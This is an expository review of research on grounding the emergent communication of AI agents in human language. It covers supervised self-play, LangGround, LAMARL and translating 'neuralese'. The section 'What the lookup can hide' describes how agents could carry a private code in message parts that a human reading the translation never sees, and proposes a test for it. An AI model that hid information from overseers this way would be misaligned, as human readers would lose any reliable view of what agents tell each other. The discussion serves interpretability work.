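The indirect method was the KL penalty, based on a language model trained on the captions of half the training pictures. The agents played with the other half. Their success rate fell from 95.65% without the penalty to 52.51% with it. A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51%, so the penalized messages were about as useful as ordinary captions, which people write without trying to distinguish the picture from 127 particular others.

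The messages also depended more on single important words, as human sentences do. Removing the most important word lowered the probability of the target by 0.258 on average, compared with 0.193 for the unpenalized code and 0.287 for human captions. These similarities to human language do not tie a word to its usual meaning.

For direct supervision, the speaker learned to caption a quarter of the pictures while both agents played the game with the rest. Training minimized a weighted sum of the two errors:

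L = L_caption + λ · L_game

Here λ sets how much the game counts. Havrylov and Titov tested whether playing the game would improve the captions when human data was scarce, and found that it didn't. The BLEU score was 0.195 with or without the game, though the average caption grew from 12.85 to 13.93 words. They suggested that captions meant to tell pictures apart differ from the reference captions used for scoring. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who mainly wants readable messages, because the game did no visible damage to the captions. But the experiment included no human listeners, so it could not have detected a private code hidden in good captions.

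### Two constraints on one language

*On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "supervised self-play" for all methods that combine human examples with reward. The paper describes the target language as one that must both agree with the human examples and earn high reward in the game.

The labels and the reward each rule out languages that the other allows. Suppose people have labelled four of the objects in the earlier game with ten objects and ten words. The labels alone allow any word for each of the other six objects, which leaves 10⁶ = 1,000,000 languages. Full reward alone allows 10! = 3,628,800. Only 6! = 720 languages satisfy both. Adding self-play to the four labels therefore reduces the possible languages from 1,000,000 to 720, but 719 of those still get some of the remaining words wrong.

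Lowe and colleagues used two games:

- In object reconstruction, the speaker described an object with six properties, each of which had ten possible values, and the listener had to reproduce all six. The target language was artificial, with 60 words, one for each value.
- In the image game, the listener picked one photograph out of ten. The target language was English, with a vocabulary of 100 words and captions of up to 15 words.

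For a situation x with the human message m\*, supervised learning reduces the speaker's error

L_sup = − Σₜ log p(m\*ₜ | m\*₁, …, m\*ₜ₋₁, x)

so that each word of the human message becomes more likely given the words before it. The listener learns to pick the right picture from human captions. During self-play the human message disappears, and both agents learn only from whether the listener's answer was right.

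The two kinds of update can follow many schedules:

| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play, then supervision | Agents invent a code, then learn from human examples |
| Supervision, then self-play | Agents learn from human examples, then train for reward alone |
| Random mixing | Each step is one or the other at random, as in the naming experiment |
| Alternation | After initial supervision, blocks of self-play and supervision take turns |
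| Alternation with a frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker doesn't change during self-play |
| Alternation with random freezing | The same, but the speaker is frozen only some of the time |

The main test measured how well the trained listener understood new messages in the target language. This is a fair test of whether the agents learned the language, but a weaker test of whether a person could read what the speaker sends.

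### Why human examples should come first

Lowe and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of human examples, agents did best in both games when they used all of the examples for supervised learning before any self-play. Some researchers had hoped the opposite order would work, with agents inventing a language through self-play and then learning to translate it into English from a little human data. Lowe and colleagues offered three explanations for their result.

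Inventing a language is difficult, and agents with random starting weights can get stuck exchanging uninformative messages. A few human examples give both agents a shared starting point, so informative messages are useful from the beginning.

Invented languages also differ from the target language, so the agents have a lot to unlearn. In object reconstruction, adding self-play beat supervision alone only when the agents first trained on at least 17 labelled examples. A learner who knows that each value has its own word could in principle learn all 60 words from 14 well-chosen examples. Nine examples with no values in common would sort the words into ten groups of six, and five more that mix the groups would show which word goes with which value.

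The third explanation is that later supervision can break a working code without replacing it. Suppose a listener has learned in self-play that word 7 means red and word 2 means green. A human example then teaches it that word 2 means red. Now two words mean red and none means green, because supervised learning corrects the word in the example but doesn't ensure that each colour has its own word. Lowe and colleagues saw this in a small version of the game with ten values and human examples for only some of the words. When the examples came first, self-play assigned the unused words to the remaining values and the code worked.

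To test whether better invented languages would solve the problem, the researchers wrote the languages themselves instead of having agents invent them. Each had the same structure as the target language, with only the words and their order shuffled. An agent that learned from 50 of these ideal languages and then from human examples still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent that learned from 50 speakers first trained on human examples. In theory, a learner could identify what the 50 languages have in common and use the human examples only to learn the words. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do this, so the result reflects a limit of the training method and doesn't show that invented languages are useless in principle.

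### Why human examples should not stop

In the image game, finishing the supervised training on human examples before starting self-play for reward did much worse than alternating between the two. With alternation, the agents' understanding of English usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered after the next block of supervision, and each recovery tended to end higher than the one before.

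Lowe and colleagues explain the pattern by the two constraints. Self-play moves the agents towards languages that earn reward, and some of these steps lead away from English. Supervision then brings them back to a language that fits the captions but works better in the game than the one they started with. If supervision stops, nothing corrects the drift away from English. The agents should therefore begin with supervision, as "supervision first" advises, but they also need to return to the same examples throughout training.

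Researchers who study language change use the supervision-then-self-play schedule because it lets the language drift, which builders of readable agents have to prevent. *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (2023) trained agents on a small artificial language and then on reward alone, so that they could depart from the grammar they had learned as long as they still understood each other. In *NeLLCom-X* (2024), 50 agents learned a language in which markers for grammatical roles were optional, and each then did 60 rounds of self-play on its own. The markers gradually became rarer, whether they had started in 67% or 50% of sentences. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) still uses the schedule for this purpose.

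### Training with many partners

Even with alternation, many languages usually satisfy both constraints. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on the same 10,000 captions, changing only the random starting weights. The agents often disagreed about which photograph a caption described. Their success in communicating varied from partner to partner and was slightly higher with the partners they had trained with.

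The researchers then trained a single student to imitate all 50. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the student understood English clearly better than an agent from an ordinary pair, which did better than an agent trained on captions alone. This makes sense if the pairs share what they learned from the captions but differ in their private habits, since a student that imitates all of them keeps what they have in common. Letting the 50 agents vote worked better still, but it requires running all 50 for every message.

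Populations can lose their variety, though, as members adapt to each other. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, dealt with this by letting the population grow:

1. A speaker and a listener learn from a few thousand human descriptions, and the program stores a copy of each.
2. A "meta-listener" trains with all stored speakers, in a way that prepares it to adapt quickly to each of them. A "meta-speaker" does the same with the stored listeners.
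3. The newest ordinary speaker plays with the meta-listener and the newest ordinary listener with the meta-speaker. Both then return to the human descriptions.
4. The program stores the changed agents as new members, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in an image game with English captions and in a text game where the speaker described English sentences in German. Each game used 5,000 human examples. The table gives BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

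| Training method | English captions | German sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Supervised self-play, one pair | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with periodic resets | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

Self-play improved the language here, although Havrylov and Titov had found no gain from it. Part of the German advantage may come from how the agents choose words, because the speaker trained only on human examples reached a BLEU score of 24.6 when it sampled from its 40 most likely next words. BLEU scores also did not reflect some obvious faults. The resetting population scored second best in English, yet one of its captions was "A boy in a white dress sitting bed and bed and bed".

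The tests with people are therefore more informative. Human listeners played 1,000 rounds of the image game per method with agent speakers, and human speakers supplied 400 descriptions for agent listeners. Agents from the growing population did best both as speakers and as listeners, but still did worse than pairs of people. Participants never played consecutive rounds with the same agent, so they had little chance to learn its habits. The test of agent listeners was somewhat easier than real use, because the researchers dropped human descriptions that other people found unclear or that differed too much from the reference captions. Agents from separate runs of the method also understood each other almost as well as they understood their own partners, as ad hoc teamwork requires.

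### How many labels

No experiment gives a number of labels that carries over to other tasks, but there is evidence that with too few labels, agents can do better at the task using a private code than using English. With 5,000 captions in Gupta and colleagues' image game, agents that learned from captions and reward outscored agents that had invented their own code. With 2,000 captions, the invented code scored highest, although its BLEU score was about zero. A designer can run the same comparison by training one pair of agents without labels. If that pair does much better at the task than the grounded agents, training on reward will probably keep moving the grounded agents' messages away from human language, and more labels are worth paying for.

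The coverage of the labels matters as much as their number. If the target language is a list of names, every name needs examples, because training on reward can attach a name without examples to any object that is left over. If the target language consists of sentences, the examples should include the distinctions the listener will need. For example, a thousand captions that mention a tent but never its colour will not ground the word "red".

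Other studies have tried to get more out of each label. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) compared listeners in a game about chairs. Models that had learned to generate both pictures and text did better than a listener trained only for the game when there were roughly 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, but worse when there were more than 1,000.

*CoGen* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) collected feedback from people during use instead of labelling everything in advance. Its model both described pictures to people and interpreted people's descriptions, alternating between periods of use and periods of training. Linking the two skills, so that learning one helped with the other, made learning more data-efficient. Accuracy rose by up to 26 percentage points over thousands of interactions. Gul and Artzi also report accuracy up to 17% higher than that of a system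 without the link, and more human-like language.

A rule-based program can replace human annotators if the designer knows in advance what is worth mentioning. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to describe what each agent observed. Labels made this way take almost no human effort, but they limit the agents to the program's small language. Speakers that start from pretrained models already have the words and need a different kind of human data. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains such a speaker on estimates of where a listener looks while searching for the target. These estimates show which parts of a description help, whereas a win or a loss only rates the message as a whole. Training on them led to descriptions much better suited to the listener.

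### Which schedule, and when to freeze the speaker

The evidence favours training on all the human labels first, until performance on held-out human examples stops improving, and then alternating between self-play and supervision. The length of each block needs tuning. Gupta and colleagues settled on 80 updates of self-play followed by 25 of supervision, while the naming experiment mixed the two at random in equal parts. Lowe and colleagues found only small differences among the schedules that kept returning to human data, and doubted that the ranking would hold in other tasks.

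Where training ends matters more. The last block should be supervised, because agents' understanding of the target language usually drops after self-play. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave their agents a final round of human examples before testing. The designer should also choose which saved version to use by its score on held-out human messages, since the game score may be highest when the language has moved furthest from English.

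Freezing the speaker means leaving its weights unchanged during self-play, so that only the listener learns from reward. Lowe and colleagues saw slightly better understanding of English and faster learning with this method, probably because the speaker's messages could not drift. It suits projects that mainly need a listener that understands people. However, a frozen speaker never learns which details help a listener choose, and the frozen agents did poorly when they played with each other. The compromise was to freeze the speaker at random, half of the time. If the speaker's messages are the product, the speaker has to learn from the game at some point. It is sensible to unfreeze it once it describes held-out examples well, while supervised blocks continue and people check the result.

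## Grounding the messages of agent teams in descriptions

A team that searches a building or hunts for a target acts over many steps, whereas in a picture game a message describes one picture and the reward comes immediately. Each agent in the team sees only part of the scene, and a useful message may not affect the reward until several moves later. Agents may also need to tell each other what they plan to do, which a caption of the current scene would not include.

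Human examples are harder to find for such tasks. Large collections of captioned photographs exist, but nobody has written down what an agent at a given position in a grid should tell its teammates. Researchers have instead used a small number of labelled situations, rules that turn observations into words, or messages written by large language models (LLMs).

### Tokens that have neighbours

The symbols in most picture games have no relation to each other. A network represents the third of ten symbols, for example, as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so a listener that receives an unfamiliar symbol has no basis for guessing its meaning. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) instead represented each symbol as a short list of numbers that training can adjust. The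 speaker still picks one symbol from a fixed set, but symbols with similar uses can end up close together.

In one game, an agent directed another to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three clusters. The researchers added random noise to the messages. Tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved towards each other, so a garbled message was more likely to send the listener to a nearby landmark than to a distant one. The median reward with learned tokens was −100, compared with −132 for one-hot symbols (closer to zero is better). In a related game, the researchers sent a message halfway between two learned tokens, and the listener often went to a point halfway between the two destinations.

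To connect such a space to English, Tucker and colleagues used embeddings of image class names as the tokens, for six animals and four vehicles. They mixed 100 labelled examples into the training on a two-image game and left out one animal and one vehicle. The listener then had to pick the image that matched a human-written description. It was right 70% of the time for the classes it had trained on and 56% for the two left out, where guessing would give 50%. Listeners trained on one-hot symbols could not be tested this way, because a new description has no symbol. However, they did slightly better with their own partners, at 96% against 93%.

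The researchers also tested whether people could interpret tokens that agents had arranged without human guidance. Participants saw the tokens as points on a plot, eight of them labelled in English, and guessed which of two images a ninth, unlabelled point referred to. They chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a plot of embeddings from a language model, but the difference was not significant.

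Each choice was between an animal and a vehicle, and the game had penalized agents more for confusing these two groups than for mistakes within them. Participants mainly had to see which group the new point was closer to. So a structured space can help people extend a code that someone has partly explained to them, but it doesn't provide the first labels.

### People in teams with agents

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested positioned tokens with people who had to act on them. In their first trial, a lost child on a 9×9 grid sends one token, and a parent has 20 steps to find the child. Agents trained on this task had divided the grid into nine patches with one token each, and nearby patches tended to have nearby tokens. Each participant played with an agent for 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child. The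 tokens appeared as numbered points on a panel, and participants had to work out their meanings through practice.

Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people and excluded 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Teams needed an average of 12.74 steps with positioned tokens and 13.64 with one-hot symbols. The difference came mainly from rounds in which the person was the child and sent the token (13.09 against 14.54 steps). When the person was the parent and interpreted the agent's token, the difference was not significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that people can learn to address such agents than that they can understand them. The one-hot group saw the same layout of points but with the meanings shuffled, which may have misled anyone who assumed that neighbouring points meant neighbouring places.

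The second trial examined how often agents should send messages. Each participant drove one car through a junction among five to nine cars driven by agents, none of which could see the others. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the screen, so participants did not read the tokens themselves. Removing incomplete sessions left 126 of the 142 recruits.

| How often agents could send | Crossings without a collision | Average time to decide |
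|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| About 50% of steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| About 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Agents trained to send messages less often did almost as well among themselves as agents that sent one at every step, and people did better with the agents that sent fewer. In a task with many steps, too many messages can hurt people's performance even when each message is readable.

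In both trials, someone had to decode the tokens first, either the participants through practice or the researchers through analysis. Messages in English would not need decoding, but to learn to write them, agents would need examples of what an English-speaking teammate would write in their situation.

### LangGround: examples from language models that play the task

In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) obtained these examples by letting LLMs do the task. They tested their method, LangGround, on two kinds of task. In the pursuit task, three agents on a 5×5 grid must all reach a stationary prey within 20 steps. They can see nearby cells in the easier version, but only their own cell in the harder one. In the rescue task, three agents search five rooms for five bombs. Each agent carries wire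 cutters in two of three colours, so they must help each other with bombs that need several colours.

The method works as follows:

1. Three GPT-4 agents play the task through a text interface, a program that turns each agent's view into sentences and its reply into a move. The prompt explains the rules but gives no advice on teamwork. A typical message in the rescue task asks one teammate to move to Room 3 and another to Room 5.
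2. The program stores each message together with the observation and action that went with it. This produced 2,493 entries for the easier pursuit task, 1,893 for the harder one and 2,550 for the rescue task.
3. An embedding model turns every stored message into 256 numbers.
4. Small networks then learn the task from reward. At each step, an agent chooses an action, composes a message of 256 numbers and decides whether to send it. If the store has an entry for the same observation and action, training also pulls the agent's message towards the embedding of the stored sentence.
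5. To translate a message into English, the program looks up the stored sentence whose embedding is most similar to it. A sentence from an English-speaking teammate goes through the embedding model and reaches the agents as 256 numbers.

Training minimizes

L = L_RL + λ Σₜ Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(cᵢₜ, hᵢₜ) ]

where L_RL is the loss from reward training, cᵢₜ the message of agent i at step t, and hᵢₜ the embedding of the stored sentence. A message that points in exactly the same direction as the embedding adds nothing to the loss, and one at right angles adds 1. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 in the pursuit tasks and 10 in the rescue task. When λ was too high, the agents did not learn the task well, and when it was too low, their messages did not move close to English.

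After training, the grounded LangGround agents finished the pursuit tasks about as fast as the best ungrounded method and the rescue task faster than all the other methods, over three training runs. One likely reason is that the example messages come from competent players, so imitating those messages also teaches the agents something about the task. The paper reports gains of 0.79 to 0.82 in cosine similarity to the LLM messages, and of 0.42 to 0.52 in BLEU, over ungrounded messages, which it assumes score at chance level.

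### What the lookup can hide

A person who reads LangGround's messages sees the stored sentence nearest to each message, not the message itself. The lookup returns fluent English for any list of 256 numbers, even a random one, so its output would always pass a check for structural drift. Passing that check doesn't show that the sentence is true or that it contains everything the teammates learn from the message.

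Li and colleagues trained agents on the harder pursuit task without ever placing the prey in four of the cells, then looked at what the agents sent when it appeared there. Similarity to the LLM messages was high, between 0.78 and 0.82, and three of the four example sentences named the right cell. The fourth, sent when the prey was at (1,1), was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". BLEU was 0.41 for this cell but only 0.27 for (1,3), where the example was correct. Teammates need the prey's coordinates, and neither score can be relied on to catch an error in them.

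The test is also easier than it seems. The lookup can only return sentences already in the store, so the correct sentences about the four cells must have been there. The agents had learned to produce a vector near the right sentence for a new situation, which is useful, but they can't compose a new sentence.

The messages could also carry a private code. If a message has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its sentence's embedding, the part of it at right angles to that embedding is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the whole message. Teammates trained together receive all 256 numbers and could learn to use this part, which a person reading the sentence never sees. They could also use the message's length, which cosine similarity ignores. Li and colleagues did not test for either. A simple check would be to replace every message with the embedding of its nearest stored sentence and measure how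 much the team slows down.

### How many situations need descriptions

Li and colleagues also varied how many states had example messages from an LLM. On a 10×10 grid, they provided examples for only some states, then compared the agents' messages with the LLM's in the remaining states. The 100% row is the natural reference point because every state there has an example.

| States with examples | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
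|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.224 |
| 50% | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| 100% | 0.775 | 0.633 |

The agents filled most of the gaps when they had examples for three quarters of the states, but with examples for only half, similarity in the remaining states fell by more than 50%. Teams with more examples also did better at the task. Perhaps agents can work out a message for an undescribed cell only when most of the cells around it have descriptions. The experiment covers one small task, and Li and colleagues expect the result to depend on the size of the problem and of the message.

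LangGround would also be harder to apply to larger tasks, because it uses a stored message only if the store contains the agent's current observation and action. This works on a grid with few distinct views. An agent with a camera would hardly ever see exactly the same image twice, so LangGround would have to accept similar observations as matches.

### Working with an English-speaking partner

LangGround is mainly meant for ad hoc teamwork. To test it, Li and colleagues teamed two trained agents with a GPT-4 agent that the two had never worked with. The table shows the average number of steps to finish the task, with standard deviations. The "ungrounded" agents had learned to send messages from which their observations could be reconstructed, but the messages had no connection to English.

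| Team | Pursuit, nearby cells visible | Pursuit, own cell only | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| Two LangGround, one GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Two ungrounded, one GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| Two silent, one GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

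In both pursuit tasks, GPT-4 did better with LangGround agents than with ungrounded ones, but in the rescue task the ungrounded agents were faster. Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. They suggest that the messages stay close to English in easy tasks, but that in hard tasks reward shapes them more towards what the trained team needs, so outsiders understand less.

The numbers are too noisy to support this explanation or to settle whether grounding helped. Each average comes from 24 episodes, eight in each of three runs. If we treat the episodes as independent, the difference between grounded and ungrounded agents is about 1.0 standard errors in the first task, 1.5 in the second, and 1.0 in the opposite direction in the third. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

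The advantage over silent agents is clearer in the harder pursuit task (about 4.6 standard errors) and the rescue task (about 2.6). But it cannot all come from shared English, because in the rescue task the ungrounded agents beat the silent ones by 12 steps even though GPT-4 could not understand their messages. The two trained agents in each team could presumably still understand each other.

GPT-4 was also an unusually easy partner for the trained agents, because they had learned from sentences written by GPT-4 agents. No people took part in the experiment. A person would phrase things differently and might leave out details that an LLM always includes.

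### LAMARL: words from a rule-based program

In LAMARL, a method by Toquebiau and colleagues, agents send each other messages in words. The method takes its examples from the researchers' rule-based program, which writes descriptions such as "Prey North". Each task has its own vocabulary of 6 to 11 words, mostly directions and colours.

The agents are trained with two language losses in addition to the losses for reward. The captioning loss trains an agent to describe what it sees. It uses the same word-by-word error as learning from human captions, but with the program's description in place of the human message. The contrastive loss trains the agent to understand descriptions. One network embeds the agents' observations and another embeds the descriptions, and training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers it for all other pairs. For example, the embedding of "Prey North"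 moves closer to the embeddings of views with a prey in the north and away from those of views with a prey in the south.

LangGround needs a hand-picked λ for each task, while LAMARL divides each loss by its value in the previous training round, so that they all count about equally. The parts of the network that write and read words learn from the descriptions, and the agents learn from reward how to act on them. Reward is therefore less likely to change the meaning of "north" than the meaning of a free message of 256 numbers.

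Toquebiau and colleagues compared LAMARL with silent agents and three kinds of agents that send numbers, in five tasks with seven training runs each. Two tasks were chases. In a third, the agents gathered resources that each took one to three agents to collect, and in the other two they had to find coloured landmarks. LAMARL achieved the best final result in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. Its messages averaged 1.19 words. Even a short message like "Prey North" has two words, so the agents must often have had nothing to report.

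The most informative experiment separated learning the language from using it. In a chase on an 18×18 grid, agents that learned to describe their observations but never sent messages did better than silent agents without language training. Among agents that exchanged the program's perfect descriptions, those that had also learned the language did better. Learning to describe observations apparently helps a network pick out what matters in them, so when a grounded team beats an ungrounded one, part of the gain may come from this learning rather than from communication.

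In the same experiment, agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as agents that received the program's descriptions. Sending raw observations worked worse than sending words, even though raw observations contain more information.

To test how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, the researchers assembled teams of four from up to four separate training runs and let each combination play 25,000 episodes. LAMARL had the highest success rate in every combination and declined only moderately as the teams became more mixed, while teams with invented codes got clearly worse. All LAMARL agents learn the same words from the same program, so their decline probably comes mostly from different habits of movement. The test was much easier than working with GPT-4 or a person, because the partners had all trained on the same task with the same method.

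A last test imitated a human teammate. The researchers placed agents in an empty grid and sent them messages about a prey that wasn't there. Agents told that it was in the north became more likely to move north. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already preferred to move left. The agents respond to words from outside the team, but the test involved only four directions and no conversation.

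### Comparing the two methods

Toquebiau and colleagues also tested their own version of LangGround. It was the best overall of the methods that send numbers, but it did poorly on a task where two agents must find two landmarks of the same colour, performing no better than agents that could not communicate. In the mixed-team test, its performance dropped about as much as that of agents with an ungrounded code.

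This is weak evidence against the original method. The copy's target sentences were the rule-based descriptions, so they contained none of the plans and requests that GPT-4 agents had written during play. Its agents also sent only 4 numbers, whereas those of Li and colleagues sent 256. Sentences are hard to distinguish with four numbers, which allow only four directions at right angles to each other, while six colours and nine positions already make 54 descriptions of a single landmark. Message size alone was not the obstacle, because ungrounded agents that sent two numbers did nearly as well as LAMARL on this task. The difficulty may have been making four numbers match sentence embeddings and carry useful information at the same time.

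| | LangGround | LAMARL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | GPT-4 agents playing the task | Hand-written rules |
| Content | Observations, plans and requests | Mostly directions and colours |
| Message | 256 numbers | About one word on average |
| What a person reads | Nearest stored sentence | The message itself |
| Training runs per task | 3 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar partners | GPT-4 | Agents from other runs |

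The evidence that messages mean what they appear to mean is stronger for LAMARL, largely because readers and teammates receive the same words. But its target language is so small that agents can only report where they see prey, and can't ask for help or announce a plan. LangGround covers far more of what teammates need to tell each other, but its readers depend on a translation that may be wrong or incomplete. The rules are the better choice when a designer can list the important facts in advance. When that is impossible, LLM examples are more promising, provided that someone checks the translated sentences against what the agents saw.

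A fair comparison would give both methods the same descriptions, let LangGround use its full 256 numbers, and test both with human partners. So far, people have worked in a team with such agents only in the trials of Karten and colleagues, and those agents did not use English.

### Training agents on messages written by LLMs

More recent work uses LLMs to prepare agents for the many ways people phrase the same thing. LLMs can also send and read messages while a team works, but they may respond too slowly for an agent that has to brake or steer. *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, instead trains a small, fast agent to understand free-form English. It appeared in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

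An LLM first writes many phrasings of each message the agent might receive. A standard model turns these into sentence embeddings, and a second network learns to compress each embedding into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The agent then trains for reward with the compressed message as an additional input. Without compression, the agent would have to learn what the sentences mean and how to act on them at the same time.

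Srikanth and colleagues tested this in two single-agent tasks. One agent landed a spacecraft using messages giving the locations of invisible danger zones, and another drove on a motorway using messages indicating the side from which a car would merge. With messages worded in ways it had not seen during training, the first agent averaged a reward of −3.36, compared with −7.40 without messages. The second averaged 18.17, compared with 13.98. Both differences were significant, with effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.31 standard deviations.

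The agents thus got useful information from unfamiliar sentences. But they were compared only with agents that received no messages, so the result does not show how much of the benefit a short list of fixed commands would have given. The sender was a script that always told the truth and never learned, so its language could not drift. Because the agents only listened, the experiment did not test how well they could send messages. Srikanth and colleagues plan to add unreliable messages and a cooking task in which both agents can talk.

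In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), the LLM writes computer code rather than example sentences. It receives a description of the task and of what each agent can observe, and its code turns observations into messages. A separate network then tries to reconstruct the full situation from each agent's own information and the messages it receives. The LLM revises the code twice based on the results, first to add missing information and then to help agents that still have less information than the others.

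In one battle from the computer game StarCraft II, a scout can see the enemy and ten other units have to attack it together. The original code sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which is of little use to a unit that doesn't know where the scout is. The first revision added information about the scout's position, and the second added a fixed reference point and a name for each unit. The average win rate across the StarCraft scenarios was 68.5% with the original code, 77.8% with the first revision and 82.9% with the second.

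The code defines what each number in these messages stands for, and reward training does not change the code. An engineer with the code could therefore read a log of the messages, but because they are not sentences, a human teammate in the middle of a task would need a program to translate them. Bae and colleagues did not test the messages with either kind of reader.

They criticize LangGround for requiring LLM agents to act in the task at every step, which is expensive and works best where a text interface exists. The criticism applies to collecting the examples, but once trained, LangGround agents act without an LLM and need only the embedding model and the stored sentences to communicate in English.

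## Translating a protocol after training

A translator leaves the agents' protocol as it is and changes only what a person reads. LangGround's nearest-sentence lookup was a simple translator, but it relied on agents trained to send vectors close to the embeddings of English sentences. For an ungrounded protocol, a translator has to infer what the messages mean from how the agents use them.

Machine translation normally learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, but nobody speaks both English and a private machine code, so nobody can supply such pairs. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) instead translates messages by comparing the situations in which they occur. The agents sent each other vectors of 64 numbers, which the researchers nicknamed "neuralese". The method needs examples of agents playing a game with agents and of people playing the same game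 with people, but agents and people never have to play with each other.

### Matching messages by the belief they create

Andreas and colleagues count an utterance as a translation of a message if both would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. The belief that message z creates is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

where x_a is what the speaker observes, x_b is what the listener observes, and the sum runs over every situation x′ the speaker might be in. This is Bayes' rule. The listener starts from what is likely given its own view, then gives more weight to situations in which the speaker would often send z. One network estimates p(z | x) by imitating the agents, and another does so for people by learning from transcripts of their games.

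The mismatch between a message z and an utterance z′ is the average divergence between the two beliefs:

q(z, z′) = E[ Σ β(z, x_b) log ( β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b) ) ]

The sum runs over the speaker's possible situations, and the average gives most weight to cases where both z and z′ are likely. If the beliefs are identical, q is zero. For each utterance on a list, the translator estimates q from sampled situations, then picks the utterance with the lowest q.

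Suppose a car is in a junction half the time and waiting outside it the other half, and the listener cannot see the car. Agents use messages A and B, and people say "crossing" or "okay".

| Message or utterance | Probability if in junction | Probability if waiting | Listener's belief that the car is in the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| "crossing" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
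| "okay" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |

For A and "crossing", q is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04, while for A and "okay" it is 0.55. For B, q is 1.15 with "crossing" and 0.23 with "okay". The translator therefore turns A into "crossing" and B into "okay". A listener who guesses the car's position from these translations is right 90% of the time, as often as one who knows the code.

A more conventional translator would translate A as whatever people say most often in the situations where the agents send it, which is "okay" (63% of the time). It would also translate B as "okay", so the listener would hear the same word every time and learn nothing from it.

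"Okay" is still a poor translation of B, though the list contains nothing better. A listener who hears "okay" thinks there is a 40% chance that the car is in the junction, compared with only 10% after B. A translator of this kind should display q next to each translation, so that readers can see any remaining mismatch, such as the 0.23 here.

Andreas and colleagues considered matching messages by the actions they cause instead. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever for the shape's size. To make the listener pull the right lever for a hexagon, the translator would have to say "few", which is false. The researchers chose to match messages by beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

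They also proved that this choice limits the loss in performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener acts rationally, and q is at most D for every translation, the expected reward falls by at most √(2D). The bound is loose. In the junction example, it allows a loss of about two thirds of the maximum reward, but the actual loss is zero.

### Results with agents and simulated people

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on pairs of colours, pairs of bird photographs and a driving game in which two cars cross a junction without seeing each other. They recorded people playing the driving game nearly 400 times. The listener had to guess from a translated message which of two situations the speaker was in. The last column shows how well the same listener did with speakers of its own language.

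| Task | Speaker and listener | Random phrase | Most common phrase | Belief matching | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to simulated person | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Colours | Person to agent | 50% | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Birds | Agent to simulated person | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Birds | Person to agent | 50% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Driving | Agent to simulated person | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
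| Driving | Person to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Belief matching did best in every row. With colours, the simulated person understood the agents' translated messages slightly better than those of human speakers, perhaps because the agents had a better way to tell colours apart. But the simulated person was a simple model of which words fit which situation. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other tasks, so the first, third and fifth rows are indirect evidence about human readers. In the driving game, the translations helped only a little.

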